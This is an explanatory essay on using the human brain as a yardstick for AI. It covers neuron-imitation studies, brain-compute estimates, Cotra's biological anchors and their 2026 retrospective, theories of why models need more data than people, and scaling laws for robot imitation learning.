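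"Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks" starts with a textbook model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated this model almost perfectly. The paper then turns to a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex. The network received the same inputs as the simulated cell and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire. Predicting this well required a network with seven layers, each 128 units wide. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on nearby activity on the same branch of the cell.

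The version published in 2021 gives five to eight layers and about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). London warned against concluding from this that a biological neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out that the experiment compares one model with another, and that a real cell might do more than its simulation.

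The figure depends heavily on the kind of network used to imitate the cell. The original network had about 10 million parameters for a cell with 1,278 inputs, or roughly 7,800 per input. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a network that has slowly fading memories and adds up its inputs branch by branch, as a dendrite does. It predicted the same cell's firing as accurately with about 8,000 parameters, or roughly 6 per input.

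Even 6 may be too many. To imitate a neuron, a network has to reproduce the cell's physics, most of which the animal never learned and which may be much the same in every cell of that type. Simulating a transistor accurately also takes many equations, although in a computer the transistor only acts as a switch. Imitation therefore measures how complicated the cell's behaviour is, and the brain may not use all of that behaviour to store or process information.

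In July 2026, the Hebrew University group extended the method to human cells. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describe how they trained the same three-layer network to imitate simulations of 12 rat and 12 human neurons. They scored each network by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability of firing to a millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. They turned this into an index of complexity:

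FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The two groups don't overlap in the data the researchers released on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*, where the simplest human cell scores 0.31 and the most complex rat cell 0.25. Total dendrite area explained 74 percent of the variation between cells. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the difference between the species shrank but did not disappear.

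*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), the university's announcement, presents this as a challenge to the view that human intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and connections. The index is good evidence for a more modest claim, that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. Because its scale is logarithmic, the averages of 0.38 for human cells and 0.22 for rat cells correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network's error was about twice as large for human cells. The result doesn't show how many parameters a human neuron is equivalent to, and the same type of network had used a thousand times as many parameters as necessary for the rat cell.

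Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether complex neurons help a network learn. They built networks from the imitation neurons of 2023 and trained them to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. With a fixed number of parameters, the best networks fell between those with the most units and those with the most complex units. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters, the best network they tried went from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25. AI developers may therefore be losing some performance by using only very simple units. But the parameters inside complex units counted toward the same total, so the experiment gives no reason to treat a neuron's complexity as a free gain on top of its synapses.

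### How often a parameter works

A model can also get more use out of a parameter than a brain gets out of a synapse. When a standard language model reads 1,000 tokens, it applies every parameter to each of them. The brain also reuses its synapses as a person reads one word after another, but it can't reuse them across space. A synapse in the visual cortex serves one small part of the field of view, so the brain needs separate synapses to detect the same edge on the left and on the right. Many image models apply the same parameters to every part of the picture. For such tasks, *m* could be well below 1.

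Mixture-of-experts models make the comparison ambiguous because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The total parameter count is the better match for synapses when comparing how much each system can store, since most of the brain's neurons are also inactive at any given moment. The number of parameters in use is more relevant to how much computation the model does per token.

### Which parts of the brain to count

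Much of the brain moves the body, processes the senses or keeps the heart and lungs working, none of which a language model needs to do. The cerebral cortex has only about 19 percent of the brain's neurons. *Small but Mighty*, a paper on misunderstandings about the cerebellum, puts the number in the cerebellum at more than 50 billion. The cerebellum is best known for coordinating movement, but the paper argues that it also contributes to thinking, partly on the grounds that it expanded during evolution alongside cortical regions associated with thought. A forecaster therefore can't simply leave it out of the comparison. Including it changes a neuron count much more than a synapse count, because most of its neurons have so few synapses.

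For a language model, one could count only the classical language areas, which make up perhaps 6 percent of the cortex. That share is rough, and those areas also do other things, such as helping to control speech. Language models also do a good deal that people do with the rest of the cortex, including planning and mathematics. Still, the choice matters as much as any fact about neurons:

| What the forecaster assumes | Parameters needed |
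|---|---|
| Language areas only, one parameter per synapse | 8 × 10^12 |
| Whole brain, one parameter per synapse | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Whole brain, 6 parameters per synapse | 1.1 to 2.0 × 10^15 |
| Whole brain, 7,800 parameters per synapse | 1.4 to 2.5 × 10^18 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 300,000. If parameter counts grow tenfold every three years, using the highest figure instead of the lowest would shift the forecast by more than 16 years.

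### Size and ability in animals and people

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. However, 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex alone. These counts are evidence against the idea that the total number of neurons determines intelligence, since elephants would then be far ahead of people, but they fit the idea that neurons in the cortex matter.

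Total neuron count is a better guide to ability among primates. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain whose abilities might simply reflect its larger number of neurons. This is some of the best support for the idea that scale matters in brains, but it comes from comparing brains with roughly the same basic design, which a brain and a language model don't share.

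Differences between people are harder to reconcile with a strict count. One healthy adult can have twice as many cortical neurons as another, but nobody supposes that the first is twice as intelligent. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern accepts that larger brains cause somewhat higher intelligence but finds the effect surprisingly small. He also cites hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum, usually to treat severe epilepsy. A brain can survive this loss remarkably well if it happens early in life. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the lost half was usually diseased already and outcomes vary widely, but it does suggest that a young brain has spare capacity.

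### Why small models can do so much

Gwern asks why neural networks are "so intelligent, and yet so small". GPT-3 has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If each synapse were worth a hundred parameters, GPT-3 would be a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain, and Gwern finds it hard to believe that it knows or does only a hundred-thousandth as much. Today's largest models are perhaps ten times the size of GPT-3 and can solve open problems in mathematics, which makes the puzzle harder.

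Brains may be large because they have to learn from little data. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, while the largest models train on about 10^13 words or tokens. The brain has at least 180,000 synapses for every word, whereas a model with 10^12 parameters has one parameter for every ten tokens. Kim and colleagues' best single model for scarce data was also far larger than the Chinchilla ratio implies. If more data can make up for fewer parameters, a model could match a much larger brain by training on far more text.

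One objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Gwern replies that most of this input is repetitive, and that blind or deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). He also proposes that the brain learns in large, fast steps with far more connections than it needs, which leads it to learn general rules but makes it poor at memorising. One could test this by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps at a high learning rate. Gwern considers the idea unlikely.

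Another possibility is that models learn better than brains do. Training uses backpropagation, which works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. A synapse seems to have access only to local information, and none of the learning rules researchers have proposed under that restriction has clearly outperformed backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of GPT-4 that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us". A better algorithm would explain how a model gets more ability from each parameter than a brain gets from each synapse, but the idea is hard to test while nobody knows what rule the brain uses. It is also hard to reconcile with how much data models need, unless the brain's size makes up for a worse rule.

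LeCun explains the gap by arguing that models do less than they seem to. In 2024 he said that a cat remembers, understands the physical world, plans complex actions and reasons better than the largest language models. The claim about reasoning has become harder to defend. The rest is still a fair reminder that a cat uses most of its brain for things that a text model never attempts, such as judging a jump. But a narrower range of abilities can hardly explain the whole gap. Gwern argues that if GPT-3 did a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, there would have to be 99,999 other things that each take another GPT-3, and he asks what they are.

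These explanations are compatible, and each changes the formula. If data can replace parameters, or if backpropagation uses parameters better, *m* is below 1. If models do only part of what a brain does, *f* is below 1. Gwern adds that when researchers extrapolate scaling laws to human-level performance, they generally don't find that it would take quadrillions of parameters. That counts against Wright and colleagues' higher figures, though these projections depend on converting loss into ability, which is uncertain.

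### Enough for a brain

The human brain shows that a few hundred trillion synapses can support human intelligence, given the brain's learning rule, the structure it inherits and the experience of growing up. A machine may not need as many parameters, because it can learn by a different rule and from far more text, and it has no body to run. Matching the brain's synapse count would also not be enough on its own. A network with 10^15 untrained parameters can do nothing useful, and training a compute-optimal model with 2 × 10^14 parameters would take about 4 × 10^15 tokens, 13 times Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock.

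A forecaster can use the brain's synapse count to counter the claim that intelligence requires an unimaginable number of parts. But the count doesn't show that a model with 10^12 parameters is half a percent of the way to human intelligence, or that a model of that size couldn't do most of a person's work.

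## Forecasts that use the human brain as a yardstick

A synapse count suggests how large a model might have to be, but not when anyone will build it. Forecasters who wanted a date compared amounts of computation, because the price of computation has fallen steadily for decades. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts an early attempt by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988. Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He then extended a chart of supercomputer speeds and concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but nothing like human intelligence followed. Fast enough hardware is of little use without the right program, so later forecasters also tried to estimate how much computation it takes to train one.

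### The brain in operations per second

The figure that most of these forecasts now start from comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
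- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales the machine's computation up to the whole brain.
- The limit method combines the brain's energy use with Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy that erasing a bit can take. This gives an upper bound.
- The communication method starts from how much information the brain can move around. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

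Carlsmith relies most on the first method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations to model, the total is between 10^13 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

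Calling an amount of compute "enough" assumes that somebody has the right software. The methods also don't find the minimum, since a machine might do the same work with less compute. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could already perform 10^14 FLOP per second, so ten of them would have matched the central estimate. Training takes far more compute. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more.

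### From computation to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast on this estimate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30 percent a year. The calculation has six steps:

1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.
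2. Human designs are probably less efficient than the brain, so the model needs ten times as much, or 10^16.
3. Neural networks perform a fairly fixed number of operations per parameter. At human speed, that implies 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and Cotra centres her estimate on 3 × 10^14.
4. The number of training examples grows with the number of parameters, at a rate taken from scaling laws.
5. Multiplying these figures gives the training compute.
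6. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets raise what a developer can afford each year, until it covers the bill.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the model's computation per second of experience, *P* is its number of parameters, and *K* and α (about 1,700 and 0.8) set how many examples it needs. *H* is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. *H* is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

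Cotra works through a small case, a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She takes an hour of play as the horizon, and assumes 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second:

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 2020 prices that would have cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore considered three versions of the brain-sized network, along with three other anchors:

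| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, typically half a minute per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, typically nine hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
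| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, typically a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have ever computed | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor assumes 10^21 worm-like animals alive at any time, each computing 10^4 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds. The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second over 10^9 seconds (32 years), or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because models already needed far more experience than people. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could easily have afforded, reasoning that somebody would already have trained such a model and profited from it.

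*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's best guess as an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. The chance by 2036 fell to 2 percent with conservative inputs and rose to 45 percent with aggressive ones. Two years later she moved her median to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful about training with short horizons, and seen faster progress than she expected. The Chinchilla results pushed slightly toward later dates. If data must grow in proportion to parameter count *P*, not *P*^0.8, a model 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 needs about four times as much extra data as she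 had assumed.

### How far an error moves the date

The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 10^11 times the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3. Better algorithms count towards this increase, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Compute adjusted for better algorithms is called effective compute. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, the increase takes just under 20 years.

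Now suppose that the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second and not 10^15. *F* becomes ten times larger. So does *P*, which raises the number of examples by 10^0.8, or 6.3. The training compute is then 63 times larger:

| Change to the inputs | Training compute (FLOP) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 |
| Horizon ten times longer | 3 × 10^35 | 2042 |
| Brain computes ten times more | 2 × 10^36 | 2043 |
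| Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year | 3 × 10^34 | 2031 |

Cotra's own dates were later because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so fast. An error in the brain figure also matters more when growth is slow. If spending had stopped rising, and chips and algorithms each doubled what a dollar buys every two and a half years, the factor of 63 would take seven and a half years to make up instead of three.

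The last row of the table is close to what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was roughly right about spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year, not 1.3 times as she had assumed. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. But matching an old classifier was an easy target, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements there. Progress at the frontier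 was faster.

Crox's recalculation of a later version of the model, using Epoch AI's figures, gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour because it agrees with current opinion. But agreement with other forecasts is weak confirmation, and the outcome isn't known yet. The episode does show that an input unrelated to the brain can move the date more than a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation would.

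### Critics on both sides

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is worthless, however carefully anyone estimates the inputs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either uses it.

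He argues that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first, but they don't know the other two. He thinks a machine could match the brain with less computation. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do an enormous amount in parallel, whereas a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another.

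Cotra's model allows for growing knowledge through the algorithmic progress in step 6, and she doesn't assume that AI will work like a brain. Her anchors are supposed to indicate how much compute would suffice, but they range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so they constrain the answer very little. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* makes a milder version of this complaint, that the model has many free variables and produces a very broad range. The history of the forecast partly supports Yudkowsky, because its largest error was in the growth of knowledge. But he expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant, and so far researchers have measured progress quite well as growth in effective compute.

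*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. It lists ten things that must go right by 2043, including inventing the algorithms (60 percent), teaching machines faster than people learn (40 percent), running them for under $25 an hour (16 percent), building good, cheap robots (60 percent) and avoiding a derailing war (70 percent). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the product of all ten is 0.4 percent.

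They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a small number, but argue that every step is necessary and that their estimates account for how the steps depend on each other. The brain estimate mostly affects the step they put at 16 percent. If that step were certain, the total would rise to 2.5 percent. If the first two steps were certain as well, the total would still be about 10 percent, because the estimates for robots, chip factories, regulation and war would continue to lower it. A reader can therefore reject their neuroscience and still get a low figure, provided the remaining estimates hold.

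Their estimate of the computation needed to run an AI now looks too high for mental work. A model with 10^12 parameters takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce a token. At 50 tokens a second, that comes to 10^14 FLOP per second, a millionth of the low end of their range for the brain. A thousand copies working on the same problem would still use only a thousandth of that low-end figure.

### The anchors in 2026

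No AI has yet made the economy grow by 30 percent a year, so nobody can say which of Cotra's anchors is right, but the evidence now favours the lower ones. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is at most a hundred times Carlsmith's estimate of what a human brain computes in 32 years. Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since then, 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to 3^6 times as much in 2020, or about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is slightly above her lifetime anchor, but 140 times below the short-horizon anchor and 400,000 times below the medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily.

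The models that solve open problems in mathematics may have used more compute. Even a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for the largest so far, would be equivalent to only about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Forecasters who expected machines to need brain-sized networks before they could do original intellectual work were wrong. Proving theorems still differs from transforming an economy, and a person's job can include work that mathematics doesn't, such as managing a project for years.

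In 2020, Cotra wrote that the lifetime anchor could turn out to be right if developers could use a model much smaller than the brain, with perhaps 10^11 or 10^12 parameters, and train it on examples lasting a few seconds. She thought it quite unlikely that such a small model would be enough, because that implied human designs were far more efficient than evolution's. Something like this has since happened. The largest models have about as many parameters as a mouse has synapses (10^12), and they learned mostly by predicting the next token, yet they can complete software tasks that take people many hours. This supports the view of researchers who told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks has also helped, so it isn't clear how capable the models would have become with short-horizon training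 alone.

### The gap in learning data

These models still need far more text than a person does. By Mordecki's estimate, a person encounters at most a billion words by adulthood, about a ten-thousandth of what the largest models train on. Cotra calculates that a person would need about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. At the same speed, Qwen3's 36 trillion would take about 360,000 years.

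Some of the difference in training data goes toward breadth, since a large model covers more languages, programming libraries and areas of law than any person knows. But GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost every subject than any human has read, and it was still worse than people at nearly all jobs that involve language.

One explanation is that people learn from much more than words. In the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a commenter estimates that the senses take in a million bits a second, or 10^15 bits over 10^9 seconds. Ten trillion tokens, at no more than 20 bits each, contain at most 2 × 10^14 bits, so by this count the person has received more. Gwern makes the strong objection that most of this input is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that image models can reduce a picture to a few hundred or thousand tokens, and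 that training on images as well as text hasn't greatly changed how quickly models improve with scale. Adding images should have made a large difference if sight were what the models lacked. The commenter replies that early sensory experience may still give children a grasp of physical things that makes later reading more productive.

Evolution could also have done some of the learning in advance, and babies may be born with some sense of faces, objects and the structure of language. But the human genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. It holds about 750 megabytes, which has to cover the whole body, while a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,300 times as much. Evolution could still have supplied a good way of learning and a few useful biases, which take far less space.

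Children can also choose what to learn from, by asking questions and trying things out. In theory, a learner who picks the most informative examples needs far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children's choices look poor. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and Gwern spent weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound.

A better learning rule would explain the gap most directly, but researchers have not yet found one in the brain that clearly outperforms backpropagation. Birds also do more with a small brain than primates do, which makes it hard to argue that evolution perfected the primate brain.

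Another reason is that a long childhood is dangerous. A developer can double a model's training data for roughly the price of doubling its size. An animal would need a childhood twice as long to double its data, and so would have twice as much time in which it could die before having offspring. A larger brain uses more energy, but that is probably less of a disadvantage. If so, evolution would have favoured brains that are far too large for their data by Chinchilla's standard, whatever rule they learn by.

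### Training on a child's share of words

The fairest comparison trains a model on no more language than a child gets. BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. On tests of grammar, the best entry in the first round did about as well as models trained on thousands of times more text. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard to imitate childhood, but most gained little from it.

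So a network can learn most of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears. Much of the remaining gap must concern knowledge and reasoning, which grammar tests barely measure. Gwern lists BabyLM among several cases in which networks learn from small data about as well as people or animals do. In another case, a model learns to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. But that model had already been trained on a large part of the web, so it should be compared with an educated adult rather than a baby.

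Gwern also notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people can. This undermines his 2020 argument, which attributed the gap between a model's loss and a human's to reasoning. He suspects that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter. If so, forecasters can't use human-level loss to predict when models will match human ability, because models can reach that loss long before then.

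### Gwern's catapulting hypothesis

Gwern's own explanation is that a brain is an enormous network trained very aggressively on a small amount of varied, well-chosen data. With a low learning rate, a network settles into the nearest set of parameters that fits its data, and it may fit the data by memorising it. A high learning rate makes the steps too large for the network to stay in such a narrow region, so it is repeatedly thrown out, or "catapulted", until it lands in a broad region where small changes to the parameters hardly matter. Solutions there tend to capture general rules.

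A network trained this way would perform badly until late in training and remember few of its examples. Gwern thinks this could explain why children develop in fits and starts and why adults remember almost nothing of early childhood. He also predicts that such a network would resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it. Ordinary networks are still vulnerable to these after more than a decade of research, so resistance to them is a useful test. If a very large model trained this way were as easy to fool as the rest, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

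Gwern rates his proposal "unlikely", and the evidence for it is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that oversized models learn more from scarce text when strong weight decay discourages memorising. But their most optimistic extrapolation was worth only about five times as much data, which would still leave models needing at least 2,000 times as much as people. They also didn't test the large, unstable steps on which the proposal depends.

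If he is right, the brain would become a better guide to a model's size but a worse guide to the compute needed to train it. By the usual formula, training a model with 10^14 parameters on a single pass through a billion tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as Chinchilla took in 2022. Holding the parameters in memory would be harder, since they would take up some 100 terabytes at 8 bits each.

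## Whether robots improve with scale as language models did

The argument from scale assumes that what holds for text also holds for other domains, and physical work is the hardest test of that assumption. Language models were trained on text that people had been putting on the web for decades, but hardly anyone had been recording robots' movements. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise a shared collection of robot data, says in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the largest datasets in robot research around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Companies have since gathered hundreds of thousands of hours, which is enough to plot scaling curves for robots too.

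### From camera images to movements

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes a typical design. An ordinary model trained on images and text processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network combines the result with the robot's current joint positions and generates a short sequence of movements. This network starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five steps until they describe how far the robot's hand should move and turn from where it is now. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats.

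Such a model learns by imitation. Usually, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the model until it can predict roughly the person's movements from the same images. The error, which plays the same role as a language model's loss, is normally the squared difference between predicted and recorded movements, averaged over many moments.

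Construction Physics lists three drawbacks of teleoperation. Every hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time, operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Some companies therefore record people without a robot. These people hold grippers fitted with cameras or wear a camera on their head, and software converts their hand movements into movements a robot could make.

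### What web pretraining contributes

A model trained on web data can recognise a charger and interpret the instruction "plug in the charger". But web data contains very little information about how hard to push, what it feels like when a pin catches the edge of the socket, or which commands turn a particular robot's wrist by two degrees.

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much web knowledge helps a robot. The researchers, from three Chinese universities and the robotics company Galbot, took six image-and-text models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and froze them so that robot training could not change them. They then trained the same movement network on top of each model, using the same robot recordings.

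With ten demonstrations per task, the robot with the largest model succeeded 87.8 percent of the time on a set of simulated tabletop tasks, slightly more often than one with a 2-billion-parameter model and 50 demonstrations (85.6 percent). When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings without retraining, it succeeded 45.1 percent of the time, while no smaller model exceeded 31.3 percent. On a real two-armed robot, it plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for the small model. Most of that improvement came in aligning and inserting the plug rather than reaching for it, which is surprising if models learn only recognition from web data. With only ten attempts per model, however, two equally good models would show a gap this wide about once in 17 comparisons.

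It isn't clear that model size made the difference. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, the models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters all scored between 43 and 46 percent, and only the largest did better, at 54.9 percent. That model comes from a different developer and has a different architecture, so some of its advantage may be due to better training. Not all developers have moved to larger models. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 still uses a 2-billion-parameter model to process images and instructions.

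General models may need less robot training than this suggests. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly and used physical feedback to improve its actions, although its reasoning makes each decision slow and expensive.

### Variety and repetition

The most careful early study of robot data is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024). The researchers recorded people using hand-held grippers to pour water from a bottle into a mug and to place a computer mouse on its pad. The main experiment used 32 places, each with its own bottle or mouse, and about 120 recordings from each. They trained robots on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of these settings, then tested them in eight new places with unfamiliar objects. Testers scored each attempt in stages, from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). The robots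 made more than 15,000 attempts over the whole project.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law in the number of places or objects, *X*:

1 − score = β X^−α

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reports exponents from 0.446 to 0.844, so doubling the variety removes between 27 and 44 percent of the shortfall.

More recordings of the same settings soon stopped helping. Lin and colleagues had more than 6,400 recordings from 16 settings, with four objects in each, but performance levelled off at about 800. They concluded that 50 recordings in each of 32 settings should be enough, and tried this on two new tasks. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In unfamiliar settings, the robots folded towels successfully 87.5 percent of the time and unplugged chargers 90 percent of the time.

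Language models also learn less from repeated text than from new text, but repetition becomes a problem sooner with robot data, because even a new recording can be nearly identical to an old one. Hours of recording are therefore a poor measure of a robot dataset unless one also knows how varied the recordings are.

The fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 settings, a prediction Lin and colleagues left for others to test. They had only six points per curve, too few to estimate a lower limit on the shortfall. Each robot had also learned only one task, so the results show how a single skill carries over to new kitchens and offices, not how a robot gains new skills.

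Enlarging the network that processes images raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the movement network did not help. The image network also needed web-style pretraining. A network of the same size trained only on the robot recordings scored 0.03.

Sartor and Thompson looked for similar patterns in 327 papers from across the field. They found that 13 percent had varied the amount of data, the model size or the compute, and fitted a separate power law to each series of success rates. Robots generally improved as each of the three increased, and Sartor and Thompson conclude that performance rises notably faster with scale on robot tasks than on language tasks.

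That comparison overstates how well robots improve with scale. Its exponents for language, between 0.05 and 0.1, come from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted them to the total loss, including the irreducible part. The two Chinchilla fits separate out the irreducible loss and give data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, and the higher one is not far below Lin and colleagues' lowest figure. Sartor and Thompson also accepted any series with at least three points. Their formula has three constants, so it can fit almost any three points on a rising curve exactly, and a good fit to so few points is not evidence for the formula. Researchers are also presumably more likely to publish a series in which more data helped.

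### Hundreds of thousands of hours

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the start-up Generalist AI in November 2025, reports results on a much larger scale, using 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each further on 16 sets of tasks, such as handling clothes and packing fast food. The error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, with constants that depend on the task. Success rates on real robots also rose, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. Generalist interprets this as a minimum size that a model needs to learn from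 large amounts of physical interaction data.

A simpler explanation is that once any model has enough data, its size limits how far its error can fall, as the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula describes. Xiaomi's results fit this. The company has more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers but ran its scaling tests on about 20,000. In those tests, going from 2 billion to 10 billion parameters reduced the error less than adding data did, and models trained on only an eighth or a quarter of the data began to memorise it. Model size may matter more at 270,000 hours than at 20,000.

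NVIDIA, together with two American universities, used video of people. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, from which software had estimated the position of the wrists and fingers. They then trained it on five difficult tasks for a robot with human-like hands, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Pretraining on 1,000 hours gave an average task completion score of 0.30, and 20,000 hours gave 0.71. These scores include partial credit. The error in predicting hand movements on new video followed a straight line in the logarithm of the hours:

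L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

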